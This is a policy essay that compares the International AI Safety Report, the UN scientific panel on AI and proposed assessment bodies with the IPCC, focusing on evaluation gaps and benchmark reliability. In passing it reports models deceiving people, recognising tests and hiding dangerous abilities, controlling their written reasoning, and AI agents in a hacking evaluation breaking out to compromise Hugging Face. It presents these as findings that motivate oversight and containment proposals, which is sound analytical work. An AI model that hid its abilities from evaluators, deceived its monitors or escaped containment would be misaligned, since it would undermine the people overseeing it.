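The dispute also threatened the IPCC's funding, and the United States, its largest funder, had left in January 2026. Governments finally agreed on a 2027 budget at an online meeting in December but postponed talks on the schedule until a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

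## Two AI assessments already at work: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Two groups of experts already assess AI research for governments, and neither has to get its text approved line by line as the IPCC does. One group writes the International AI Safety Report, which began with a summit in the UK in 2023. The other is a 40-member panel that the United Nations created in 2025. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

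### Who writes the Safety Report

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, world leaders asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. Bengio's team published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025. The second full edition, published in February 2026, draws on evidence that appeared before December 2025.

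More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to act on, so a government's nominee can object to a sentence but can't delete it. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

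This spares the writers the bargaining of an IPCC approval session, but readers have to rely more on the writers' judgement. Bengio and colleagues mention no public record of comments and replies like the IPCC's, so it is harder to find out which objections they rejected and why.

The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can correct mistakes about their own models, but they have an interest in how the report describes them. Part of the secretariat works at the UK AI Security Institute, which runs its own evaluations.

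The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated advisers, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China, India, Saudi Arabia and the UK, but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Many American academics and companies still contributed, so the edition lacks American political backing more than American expertise. Nominating an adviser doesn't commit a government to much, and Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

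The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For the second, the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. It explained that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN panel could cover the broader effects on society.

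### Uncertainty without a fixed scale

The International AI Safety Report describes agreement in ordinary words, without scales of confidence and likelihood like the IPCC's. One table lists what "most experts agree" AI systems can do, such as write code for narrow tasks, and what they can't do, such as carry out a project lasting several days on their own. The table cites no survey or count, so a reader can't tell whether "most" means 55% of experts or 95%.

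The phrase also does not indicate the quality of the evidence, which the IPCC grades separately from agreement. Experts may agree because many good studies reach the same conclusion, or because they have all read the same study.

The report sorts risks roughly by how well researchers have documented them. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on harm from AI-generated media as robust, while the evidence for some future risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Each section also describes gaps in the evidence. Readers can use this to compare whole categories of risk, but not to decide which of two conflicting studies to trust.

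The report presents four OECD scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, and finds little agreement on which is most likely. It also cites projections that developers will use computing power two to six times more efficiently each year. Over four years, the lowest rate would compound to a 16-fold improvement (2⁴) and the highest to almost 1,300-fold (6⁴).

### The evaluation gap and the evidence dilemma

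Bengio and colleagues' main finding about evaluations is that a system's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice, which they call an "evaluation gap". They attribute this gap to outdated benchmarks, contamination and tests that cover only a narrow set of tasks.

Several studies they cite illustrate the gap. In one, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster on complex tasks, but it slowed them down by 19%. A third found that a model's accuracy on its own does not reliably predict how well a person performs with its help. Results also depend on which users a test represents. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the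 United States and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

Tests often make a system look more useful than it is, because real work is messier. But they can also make it look less dangerous than it is, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a failed task may only mean that the evaluators chose a poor prompt. So a government can't correct the scores simply by lowering them all.

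This makes what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" harder to resolve. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Better evaluations would shorten the wait only if they predicted what happens after release.

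### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. After an open call for candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 people. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

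The members serve for three years and come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, so Americans sit on the panel despite their government's vote. The resolution requires the panel to publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend particular policies. It also excludes military uses of AI from the panel's work, which leaves a gap in its coverage of risk because the same hacking or biological skills can serve both armies and criminals.

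Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may not take instructions from governments or anyone else, and no government approves their text. The panel (2026) describes its first report as a broad consensus and does not expect every member to endorse every point. Like Bengio and colleagues, the panel has no fixed scale for confidence. It lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including effects on jobs and the misuse of biology.

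The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the UN's web page for the report, the next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

### Six measurement problems and three responses

The panel first claims that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. It identifies six problems for evaluators and three broad responses.

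One response is to build tests that change over time and require a system to carry out tasks in a working environment. Such tests cost more than a set of questions, and the panel notes that few organisations have invested enough to create them.

Another is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers can, for example, train a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. The panel also counts a model's written reasoning as interpretability, provided it is readable and reflects how the model reached its answer. That condition has since become harder to meet, because GPT-6 Astra is far better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

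The panel's remaining response is to keep measuring after release, using incident reports and anonymised data on how people use AI. Companies have no common standard for sharing such data without compromising privacy, and nobody can monitor every use of a downloaded model.

The panel does not match its responses to the problems. The table below does so.

| Problem | Response that could help |
|---|---|
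| Companies know more about their models than outsiders do, and design most of the safety tests | None of the three on its own |
| Models memorise published answers | Tests that change over time |
| Models score almost perfectly on more and more benchmarks | Harder tests in working environments |
| Models can deceive people | Interpretability |
| Models may recognise a test and hide dangerous abilities | Interpretability and measurement after release |
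| Agents carry out long tasks with tools and affect one another | Tests in working environments and measurement after release |

The problem in the first row is the most serious because the other responses depend on solving it. Outsiders can't apply many interpretability methods to a closed model without access to its internal activity, and they can't study how people use it without the company's data. The panel says AI lacks the independent assessment that is standard in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries. Without it, assurance that a model is safe depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

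The panel also argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 depending on which of two harnesses it used, which supports this argument.

### One doubling time in two reports

Both groups use METR's time horizons, so readers can compare how they treat the same measurements. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in its executive summary that "one study" found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling "every four to seven months".

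This range covers two periods, though it could easily be read as the uncertainty in a single rate. A chart later in the report, adapted from Epoch AI, shows a doubling time of 6.6 months over the whole series and 4.6 months since October 2024. The panel's range leaves out METR's fastest fit, about 2.9 months for models released since 2024.

Neither the executive summary nor the chart's caption mentions that the horizons assume a 50% success rate. This omission matters because the panel goes on to predict that, at the current rate, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 more doublings:

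3.8 × 4 months ≈ 15 months

3.8 × 7 months ≈ 27 months

Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about 3.4 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If that gap persists, systems would reach a month-long horizon at 80% success 14 to 24 months after reaching it at 50%. "Soon" could therefore mean a little over one year or more than four.

Bengio and colleagues are more careful about the success rate. They report that the best systems succeed half the time on tasks that take people just over two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take 25 minutes. They say the "complexity" of tasks doubles about every seven months, though METR measures the length of tasks.

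They also project that, at the current rate, AI will complete well-defined software tasks of "multiple days" by 2030. The arithmetic is roughly right if they mean an 80% success rate. The horizons they quote match those of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. January 2030 is 53 months later, or about 7.6 doublings, which multiplies a horizon by 190. The 80% horizon would grow from 25 minutes to 79 hours, or about ten working days. The 50% horizon would be around 430 hours, more than two and a half working months.

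But the starting figures were already old when the report came out. In January 2026, METR had published a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, more than double the report's figure. The UN panel's statement was more up to date but not as well explained as the report's, and a reader would need a statement that is both.

### What the benchmark chart leaves out

The UN panel's first chart shows the best published scores on three benchmarks from January 2024 to spring 2026. In the accompanying text, the panel reports these changes:

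| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions in many fields) | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |

AI systems have clearly improved, and later results on other tests confirm it. The size of each increase is harder to interpret because the chart uses the best published score, regardless of the tools or computing time used, and doesn't show uncertainty. Scores on GPQA Diamond, at 95%, are also close to saturation, a problem the panel describes on the next page.

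Epoch AI released the corrected version of FrontierMath only 19 days before the panel published its report. The corrections affected 128 of the original 300 problems (43%) in the tiers on the panel's chart.

The panel doesn't specify which version of the test produced the 88%. If it was the corrected version, the increase from 19% compares scores on two different sets of problems. If it was the original, more than two fifths of the test was faulty. The panel could have addressed either issue in a footnote.

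Bengio and colleagues also base their main benchmark chart on Epoch AI's data. The chart includes FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, a coding test in which OpenAI found many flawed problems, too late for the February edition. But in the accompanying chapter, they warn that contamination can inflate scores and that most developers don't track or disclose it, which gives readers reason to treat the chart cautiously.

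### Company figures and conflicting studies

The Safety Report synthesizes existing research and adds some new forecasts and scenarios. The UN panel's mandate is also to assess existing work. Neither group reruns tests or recalculates scores, so both depend on figures from the companies whose products they assess.

Bengio and colleagues often repeat these figures as given, but they mark many references to company sources with an asterisk, which makes those sources easier to spot. One appears beside a claim that leading models score over 80% on graduate-level science questions. The asterisk doesn't show whether anyone else has confirmed the score.

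The UN panel sometimes broadens a company's claim. It writes that "AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code", citing a single blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The word "reportedly" is a fair warning, but the sentence applies Google's claim about itself to the whole industry. The figure also depends on whether code that AI drafts and a person then rewrites counts as AI-generated.

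In a discussion of hacking, the panel reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a "1,000% surge", but its figures work out to an increase of between 1,310% and 2,015%. They also don't isolate the effect of the AI model, since Mozilla may have spent more staff time finding and fixing bugs that month.

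The need for grading is clearer when studies conflict. The panel cites American research in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs fell by about 15% relative to others, and Danish data showing effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. It treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers only a narrow group of young workers, so a reviewer would first need to compare the same age groups, occupations and years.

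The panel's treatment of biology has a similar weakness. It says studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, but the sentence cites no study. The panel does acknowledge that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Results from question sets suggested that AI gives beginners a large benefit, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit. Assessors grading these studies would have to explain how much weight to give physical work relative to written answers.

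### Speed and its costs

The panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and published a report less than four months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The IPCC takes years to produce each of its major reports. The panel can also issue short thematic briefs between annual reports. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a brief on the breach on 21 September, about ten weeks later.

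To work this fast, the panel seems to have skipped some checks that other assessments use. Its account of how it wrote the preliminary report mentions no outside review before publication. The panel describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts.

Some inconsistencies between the executive summary and the main text suggest that another round of checking would have helped. The summary says automated laboratories have made materials discovery more than ten times faster, but the main text describes a tenfold increase in the amount of data they collect, which does not necessarily speed up discovery by the same factor. The summary also says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the main text gives a figure of roughly 60%, starts from 1940, and refers only to the United States.

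These mistakes are small, but policymakers are more likely to read the executive summary than the evidence behind it. The UN panel could check its summary against the main text, as the IPCC does, but without giving governments control over the wording.

### Why agreement between the reports counts for little

Both groups conclude that evaluations lag behind AI capabilities and that governments face an evidence dilemma. The two assessments share people and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be. Bengio helps lead both, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report.

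The panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including as its source for the evidence dilemma. Both assessments use METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's benchmark data, so an error in either source may appear in both. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between, say, the instrumental record and studies of past climates.

The description of the evidence dilemma also changed slightly between the two reports. Bengio and colleagues describe the risks of both acting too early and waiting too long. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions only the danger that evidence will arrive too late. At the launch, Guterres, who is not a member of the panel, went further and told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). His advice may have reached more people than the report did.

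### The dispute over independence

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says the panel's basic difficulty is that governments need scientific advice that takes account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He warns that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance the two.

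The UN tried to provide both by having governments appoint the members and letting the members control the text. UN News describes the result as "fully independent". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies and coordinator of the panel's secretariat, went further in a UN press release, calling the realities described in the report "independently verified". "Verified" is too strong, because the panel reviewed published work and did not repeat any of the tests.

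Most of the dispute has been about money. In September 2026, Ahmed alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. He reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The panel's rules don't fully answer this kind of criticism. Members promise not to accept instructions from any outside source, but a financial tie can influence someone without an instruction. The report credits four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. It lists members by country without naming their employers, so readers can't use the list to check for connections to companies.

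The panel criticises companies for setting their own risk thresholds without outside verification and warns about the power of a few firms, so its text doesn't read like a defence of the industry. It does use company figures uncritically, but so do Bengio and colleagues, and haste and a lack of independent data are simpler explanations than sympathy. The financial ties could still be harmful, since funding can also affect which topics a panel leaves out.

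Another criticism concerns who represents the panel in public. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, Bengio was the only speaker who represented neither a country nor industry, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. No women spoke, nor did anyone from civil society. The article argues that the Council could have invited Ressa, the other co-chair, and criticises the meeting for leaving out the social and economic effects of AI, which take up much of the panel's report.

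Bengio also campaigns for particular policies. On 13 October, he was among about 400 scientists who called for an international body to oversee safety standards for AI systems capable of hacking, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and experts on a dangerous technology will often have views about how to control it. But a government that opposes the proposed body has an easy reason to question an assessment he co-chairs, even where the evidence is sound. Fixed rules for grading studies would weaken that objection, because critics would have to identify the grade they thought was wrong.

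## Proposals for an assessment body, and the objections

The Safety Report's writers and the UN panel do not run their own tests and cannot require companies to hand over test results. Proposals for a further body differ most over whether to change this. Some would create a better reviewer of existing evidence, and others an organisation that produces new evidence.

### Designs from 2023 to 2025

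The International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) is the proposal most openly modelled on the IPCC. Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued for it in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), about two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. Computer scientists and other researchers would run the panel, rather than diplomats or political appointees. They would report regularly on which models exist, what they can do, what risks they pose and how they might develop over the next three years. Suleyman argues that the panel would be cheap and free of conflicts of interest because it would do no primary research and propose no policies.

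In a fuller version of the proposal, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) want the panel to use agreed metrics, help produce them where none exist, and advance new, internationally recognised benchmarks. But a panel that helps design a benchmark has a stake in its success, so it is no longer a neutral judge of how well the benchmark measures risk.

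*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) avoids this conflict by giving the jobs to different institutions. An intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence. A governance organisation would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, and an AI Safety Project would give researchers the computing power and model access to study risks directly. The Commission would cover more than IPAIS, including the benefits of AI and the effects of regulation on innovation.

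Ho and colleagues consider the goal of their proposed Commission worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubt that a body with broad political representation could build a scientific consensus. Less formal expert panels might keep up better with the pace of change.

Another 2023 proposal was for an international consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators. It was meant to address problems in AI testing itself, such as a narrow range of evaluators, poorly distributed effort and bad incentives. The consortium would run evaluations, and its members could coordinate their response to a dangerous result.

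In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, recommended two tracks, one a broad UN process and the other a narrower report by independent experts. The UN panel and the Safety Report now roughly fill these roles, although they are less separate than they could be because Bengio is involved in both.

A European proposal from the same year would add a taskforce on evaluation standards to the bodies created by the EU's AI Act. The taskforce would define what makes a test valid and reproducible, whether the test is a benchmark, an uplift study or an attempt to provoke failures.

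In his 2025 proposal, Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He argues that nobody is doing the third for AI policy, and wants NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to run pilots based on lessons from the IPCC. NeurIPS can reach thousands of AI researchers, but far fewer specialists in biosecurity or crime, whose judgement risk models also depend on.

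### Two calls in late 2026

Security incidents in 2026, including the breach of Hugging Face, prompted about 400 scientists from 34 countries to call for a body with a more practical job. They published an open letter on 13 October about AI systems capable of hacking. The Reuters account *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes an organisation that would set standards for containment, meaning limits on what a system can reach and do, and keep a registry of significant security incidents. As a first step, the scientists want developers to disconnect models capable of hacking from outside networks.

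A letter reported in Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) proposes requiring developers to report containment failures to an international body, which would later publish them. The letter has no legal force, and its signatories want to work out the design with governments and experts in AI and cybersecurity.

The proposed body would keep a registry of what AI systems did outside the conditions their testers intended. It would not review evaluations, but the registry would provide badly needed data for risk models. To calculate a breach rate, analysts would also need to know how often developers ran the systems. Twelve breaches in a million agent runs is a rate of 0.0012%, while twelve in 10,000 is 0.12%. Analysts couldn't tell from the registry alone whether a model had more recorded breaches because it was more dangerous, because people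 used it more, or because its developer was better at detecting them.

Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, compares the idea to the investigation of air accidents, which lets the whole industry learn from each crash. He adds that countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures rather than as evidence of an existential risk. A registry could be useful even if he is right, since air accident investigators also study engineering failures.

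Four weeks after the letter, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Executives of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, also signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) also lists four civil-society signatories, among them SaferAI, a nonprofit that builds quantitative risk models.

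The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced AI and managing its risks, building on the work of the International Network. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public directory. The evaluations will focus especially on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on loss of control. Developers also agreed to make it easier for qualified independent experts to test their models.

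A directory like this could make comparisons across companies much easier if its standard format includes the harness, the number of attempts, the computing limits and the treatment of refusals. Without those fields, it could list GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with nothing to explain the difference. Results on its priority subjects are also the most likely to be sensitive, so it may have the least data on the most serious risks.

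The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Japan, the UK and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but their governments were not among the first signatories. Canada and France were the only members of the ten-member International Network among the first signatories. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government's announcement set no timetable or penalties. The declaration remains open, and the UK plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

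### Members, money and access to data

The proposals give their members very different access to evidence:

| Proposal | Who would take part | Data it could demand | What it would do with evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPAIS | Independent experts from around the world | None, because companies would share voluntarily | Review them and help produce metrics |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Governments, with scientists in working groups | None specified | Review them and encourage research |
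| Developer–evaluator consortium | AI companies and outside testers | Whatever members agree to share | Run them |
| Carnegie's two tracks | A UN process, and a separate group of experts | None of their own | Review them |
| EU taskforce | Experts within the AI Act's bodies | Documents and model access, through the AI Office | Set standards for them |
| NeurIPS process | AI researchers | None | Form a consensus on published research |
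| Body in the October letter | Still to be settled | Reports of containment failures | Record incidents that tests may have missed |
| Paris Call | Governments, companies and civil society | Results that signatories agree to publish | Run them under a common framework and collect results |

Only the EU taskforce would work alongside an authority that can already compel companies to cooperate. The AI Act lets the AI Office request documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. However, companies are likely to be more guarded with an organisation that can use their answers against them. Suleyman and colleagues instead proposed a panel that would have no regulatory authority and would protect companies' intellectual property, in the hope that developers would share detailed information.

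Most designs are vague about funding. Suleyman and colleagues want stable funding that leaves the panel free to reach its own conclusions, but they leave how to secure it for further discussion. The EU taskforce would be the easiest to fund, since it would belong to institutions that the EU already pays for. A consortium that charged its members would depend on money from the companies it tests.

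How much funding the body needs depends on whether it produces evidence itself. Suleyman's claim that a panel would be cheap is plausible if the panel only reviews existing research and writes reports, especially if its members are unpaid like the IPCC's authors. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, so two such trials a year would cost about $3.8 million for a single type of risk.

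### Evidence that companies keep private

Any body that reviews AI evaluations would face private evidence, immature science, company influence and the fear of encouraging regulation. Slow reports and government control over the text come mainly from how the IPCC is set up, which a new body would not have to copy. Cautious wording is a risk whenever a group has to agree on a text, but the IPCC's approval process increases that risk.

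The IPCC can read nearly all the research it assesses, most of it peer-reviewed, but much of the evidence on dangerous AI capabilities is in company reports that no journal has reviewed. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA*, an article about the French evaluation institute INESIA, says that outsiders can test for some risks, such as manipulation of information, but generally have to rely on developers' claims about offensive hacking and about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. This was less true by late 2026, when AISI, Irregular and SecureBio had all tested GPT-6 Astra, but those tests still depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

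Selective publication could mislead a reviewer even if every published number is correct. Suppose ten companies run the same safety test and their models fail 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 10% of the time. The average is 5.5%. If the four companies with the worst results keep them private, the published average is 3.5%, and a reviewer could not detect the omission from the six published results alone.

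Suleyman replies that companies will share more once a trusted body exists to receive their information, and that the panel can compile public information where they don't. Companies probably would share more of some kinds of information, since they already share vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, but the company with the most worrying result has the most to lose by sharing it.

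A stronger reply is that a review body can show what evidence is missing. Medical researchers register trials before they begin, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. Hong and colleagues also registered their main measure in advance. If AI developers registered their main safety tests, a reviewer could report that a company had run twelve tests and published results from seven. The Paris directory could list the other five by name and date without revealing anything dangerous.

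Companies could also give a panel confidential access, but readers would then have to trust findings based on company secrets, whereas they can trace an IPCC finding to published studies. A second vetted team could check the same material separately, which would help but would not make the evidence public. The objection therefore limits how confident an assessment body could be, but its work would still be useful.

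### Whether the science is ready

Ho and colleagues point out that 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment, and that research on the risks of advanced AI is scarce by comparison. Critics conclude that an AI panel would have little to summarise. It might also give weak findings undeserved authority.

AI research now has plenty of benchmarks, although many come with no evidence of validity. Evidence that connects a test score to harm, such as laboratory trials and risk models based on human estimates, is much scarcer.

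Ho and colleagues reply that a Commission could help develop the science by holding workshops, publishing research agendas and writing a shared conceptual framework. The intergovernmental panel on biodiversity wrote such a framework to bring together research from separate traditions. A framework for AI could let researchers check whether two studies use "uplift" or "autonomy" in the same sense before comparing their results. Bommasani also rejects the claim that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus.

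Whether the science is mature enough depends on what a government asks. Nobody can give a well-supported probability that AI will cause a catastrophe next year, and an official figure would do more harm than good. Experts can already answer other questions fairly clearly, such as whether two companies' coding scores came from different harnesses, whether a benchmark contains faulty problems, or whether a trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate. Government officials often lack the expertise to answer these questions themselves.

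Officially endorsing a particular test would be premature, though. A panel that had recommended SWE-bench Verified as its standard measure of coding in 2025 would have had to withdraw the recommendation in 2026. The benchmark would have been even harder to replace if a law had referred to it by then.

### Company influence

People with ties to AI developers co-wrote the early proposals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Suleyman, who ran the AI company Inflection at the time, helped write the IPAIS proposal. The proposal for a Commission on Frontier AI had 11 authors, of whom three worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another was an OpenAI contractor. Two of the designs depend on companies' goodwill, because companies would be members of the consortium and would supply much of IPAIS's evidence.

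Companies can influence a review without changing any numbers, by steering it towards risks they already test for or persuading reviewers to adopt thresholds that their models don't reach. But they employ many of the people who know how the most advanced systems work, so a body that excluded their staff would understand the evidence less well.

In September 2026, a reporter asked members of the UN panel about public warnings from former employees of AI companies, one of whom had said that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa, a journalist, criticised the same way of talking about risk at the same event, so Barral's remark is not evidence of industry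 capture. But Google DeepMind benefits if governments are less alarmed, which is a good reason for the panel to name its members' employers in its reports.

The best reply is to separate the people who supply evidence from those who judge it. Company researchers could submit results, answer questions and correct errors in public, but they would not grade their own company's studies or write conclusions about its models. The Safety Report's process is similar, but publishing comments and replies, as the IPCC does, would also let outsiders check whether companies had weakened the text.

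### The fear of restrictive regulation

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, objects that governments would cite a panel's official consensus on a danger to justify strict rules, and that critics of those rules would then appear to be disputing the science. This could happen even if the panel never recommended a policy.

The objection is strongest against a body that studies only risks. IPAIS would focus on safety and security, so its reports would describe dangers without the benefits that governments must weigh against them. The objection applies less to the Commission on Frontier AI, which would also assess opportunities and the effects of regulation on innovation. But its wider scope would require the Commission to review more research and involve more experts.

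Suleyman presented IPAIS partly as protection against bad regulation. He warned against charging "head first into over-regulating" before lawmakers understood the technology. A careful review can find that a danger is smaller than people feared. A lawmaker who knew the result of the biology trial, including its wide uncertainty, would be less likely to overreact than one who had seen only the question-set results.

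Governments are also regulating AI without an official consensus. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply to advanced models, but officials have no trusted review to rely on, so they must choose between claims from companies and campaigners.

Keeping evidence apart from advice is still difficult. The UN panel is not allowed to recommend particular policies. Yet according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel's second thematic brief says countries should choose technology based on the problem, their resources and their national priorities. The brief also says that countries can build their own capacity while ensuring that frontier models have effective guardrails before and during deployment. This is closer to advice than to a summary of research, though few governments would object to it. A panel that wants to convince people who are sceptical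 of regulation would do better to set out the likely effects of several options, including doing nothing.

### Reports that arrive too late

The first report of the IPCC's seventh assessment is due about 33 months after its authors were appointed. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow about 300-fold in that time (2^(33/4) ≈ 304). In an AI report on the same schedule, measurements that were current when work began would describe systems no longer in use by publication.

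A faster schedule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The 2026 Safety Report covered evidence up to the end of November 2025 and came out about two months later, in February. At the same growth rate, time horizons increase by a factor of 1.4 in two months. But if the next edition comes out a year later, readers will still be using the old one when its evidence is 14 months old, and time horizons will have grown about 11-fold by then.

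Short updates between the main reports partly address the problem of speed. The UN panel published its second brief on 22 November 2026, two months after its first. That brief covered how countries can build AI capacity rather than how dangerous new models are, so it doesn't prove that the panel could assess a new model's test results in time to affect its release. National AI institutes are better able to do that because they can test a model before it comes out.

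An assessment body can instead concentrate on findings that last longer than a model. GPT-5's exact score mattered for a few months, but some findings remain useful for years, provided someone checks from time to time that they still hold. Examples are that a harness can shift a score by tens of points, and that beginners do worse in a laboratory than results on question sets suggest. The speed of AI development is therefore a good reason to depart from the IPCC's schedule, but not to go without a review.

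### Wording that everyone can accept

If eight of ten experts put the chance of a particular harm at 5% and two put it at 40%, all ten can sign a statement that the harm is "less likely than not". But a government reading that statement would not learn that the estimates differ eightfold, or that two of the experts consider the danger serious. Experts face more pressure to write such statements when governments with opposing interests also have to approve them.

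Consensus can also limit exaggeration. At the September event, Ressa complained that people had long talked about AI as either the end of the world or nothing to worry about. Bengio wanted experts to separate what they know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", because they still disagree about the extrapolations. A report that did this consistently could discuss extreme outcomes without presenting them as established or leaving them out.

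An assessment body could publish the range of its members' estimates, with the reasons for the highest and lowest, and let members sign dissenting notes instead of requiring them all to agree on one sentence. The UN panel already accepts that its members won't endorse every point, but its report would be more informative if readers could see where members disagreed. Showing disagreement makes a report harder to quote, which is a real drawback for governments that want a clear answer, but presenting false agreement is worse.

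### Governments' control over the conclusions

Governments nominate IPCC authors from an established scientific discipline, whose members can recognise and resist a distorted account of their work. Ho and colleagues warn that AI risk has no comparably strong discipline to provide this protection. Political interests could therefore influence an AI panel more easily under the same rules.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe had a similar worry. They liked the idea of many groups building independent risk models and one body synthesising the results, but thought that political pressure could affect the synthesis. A government that disliked the highest estimate might persuade the body to leave out the model that produced it, without having to refute the estimate.

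Publishing the models offers some protection, because outsiders can repeat the synthesis with an excluded model added and see how much the conclusion changes. The body could also set its rules for including models before seeing their estimates, just as researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance. Neither safeguard works if the models rely on secret data.

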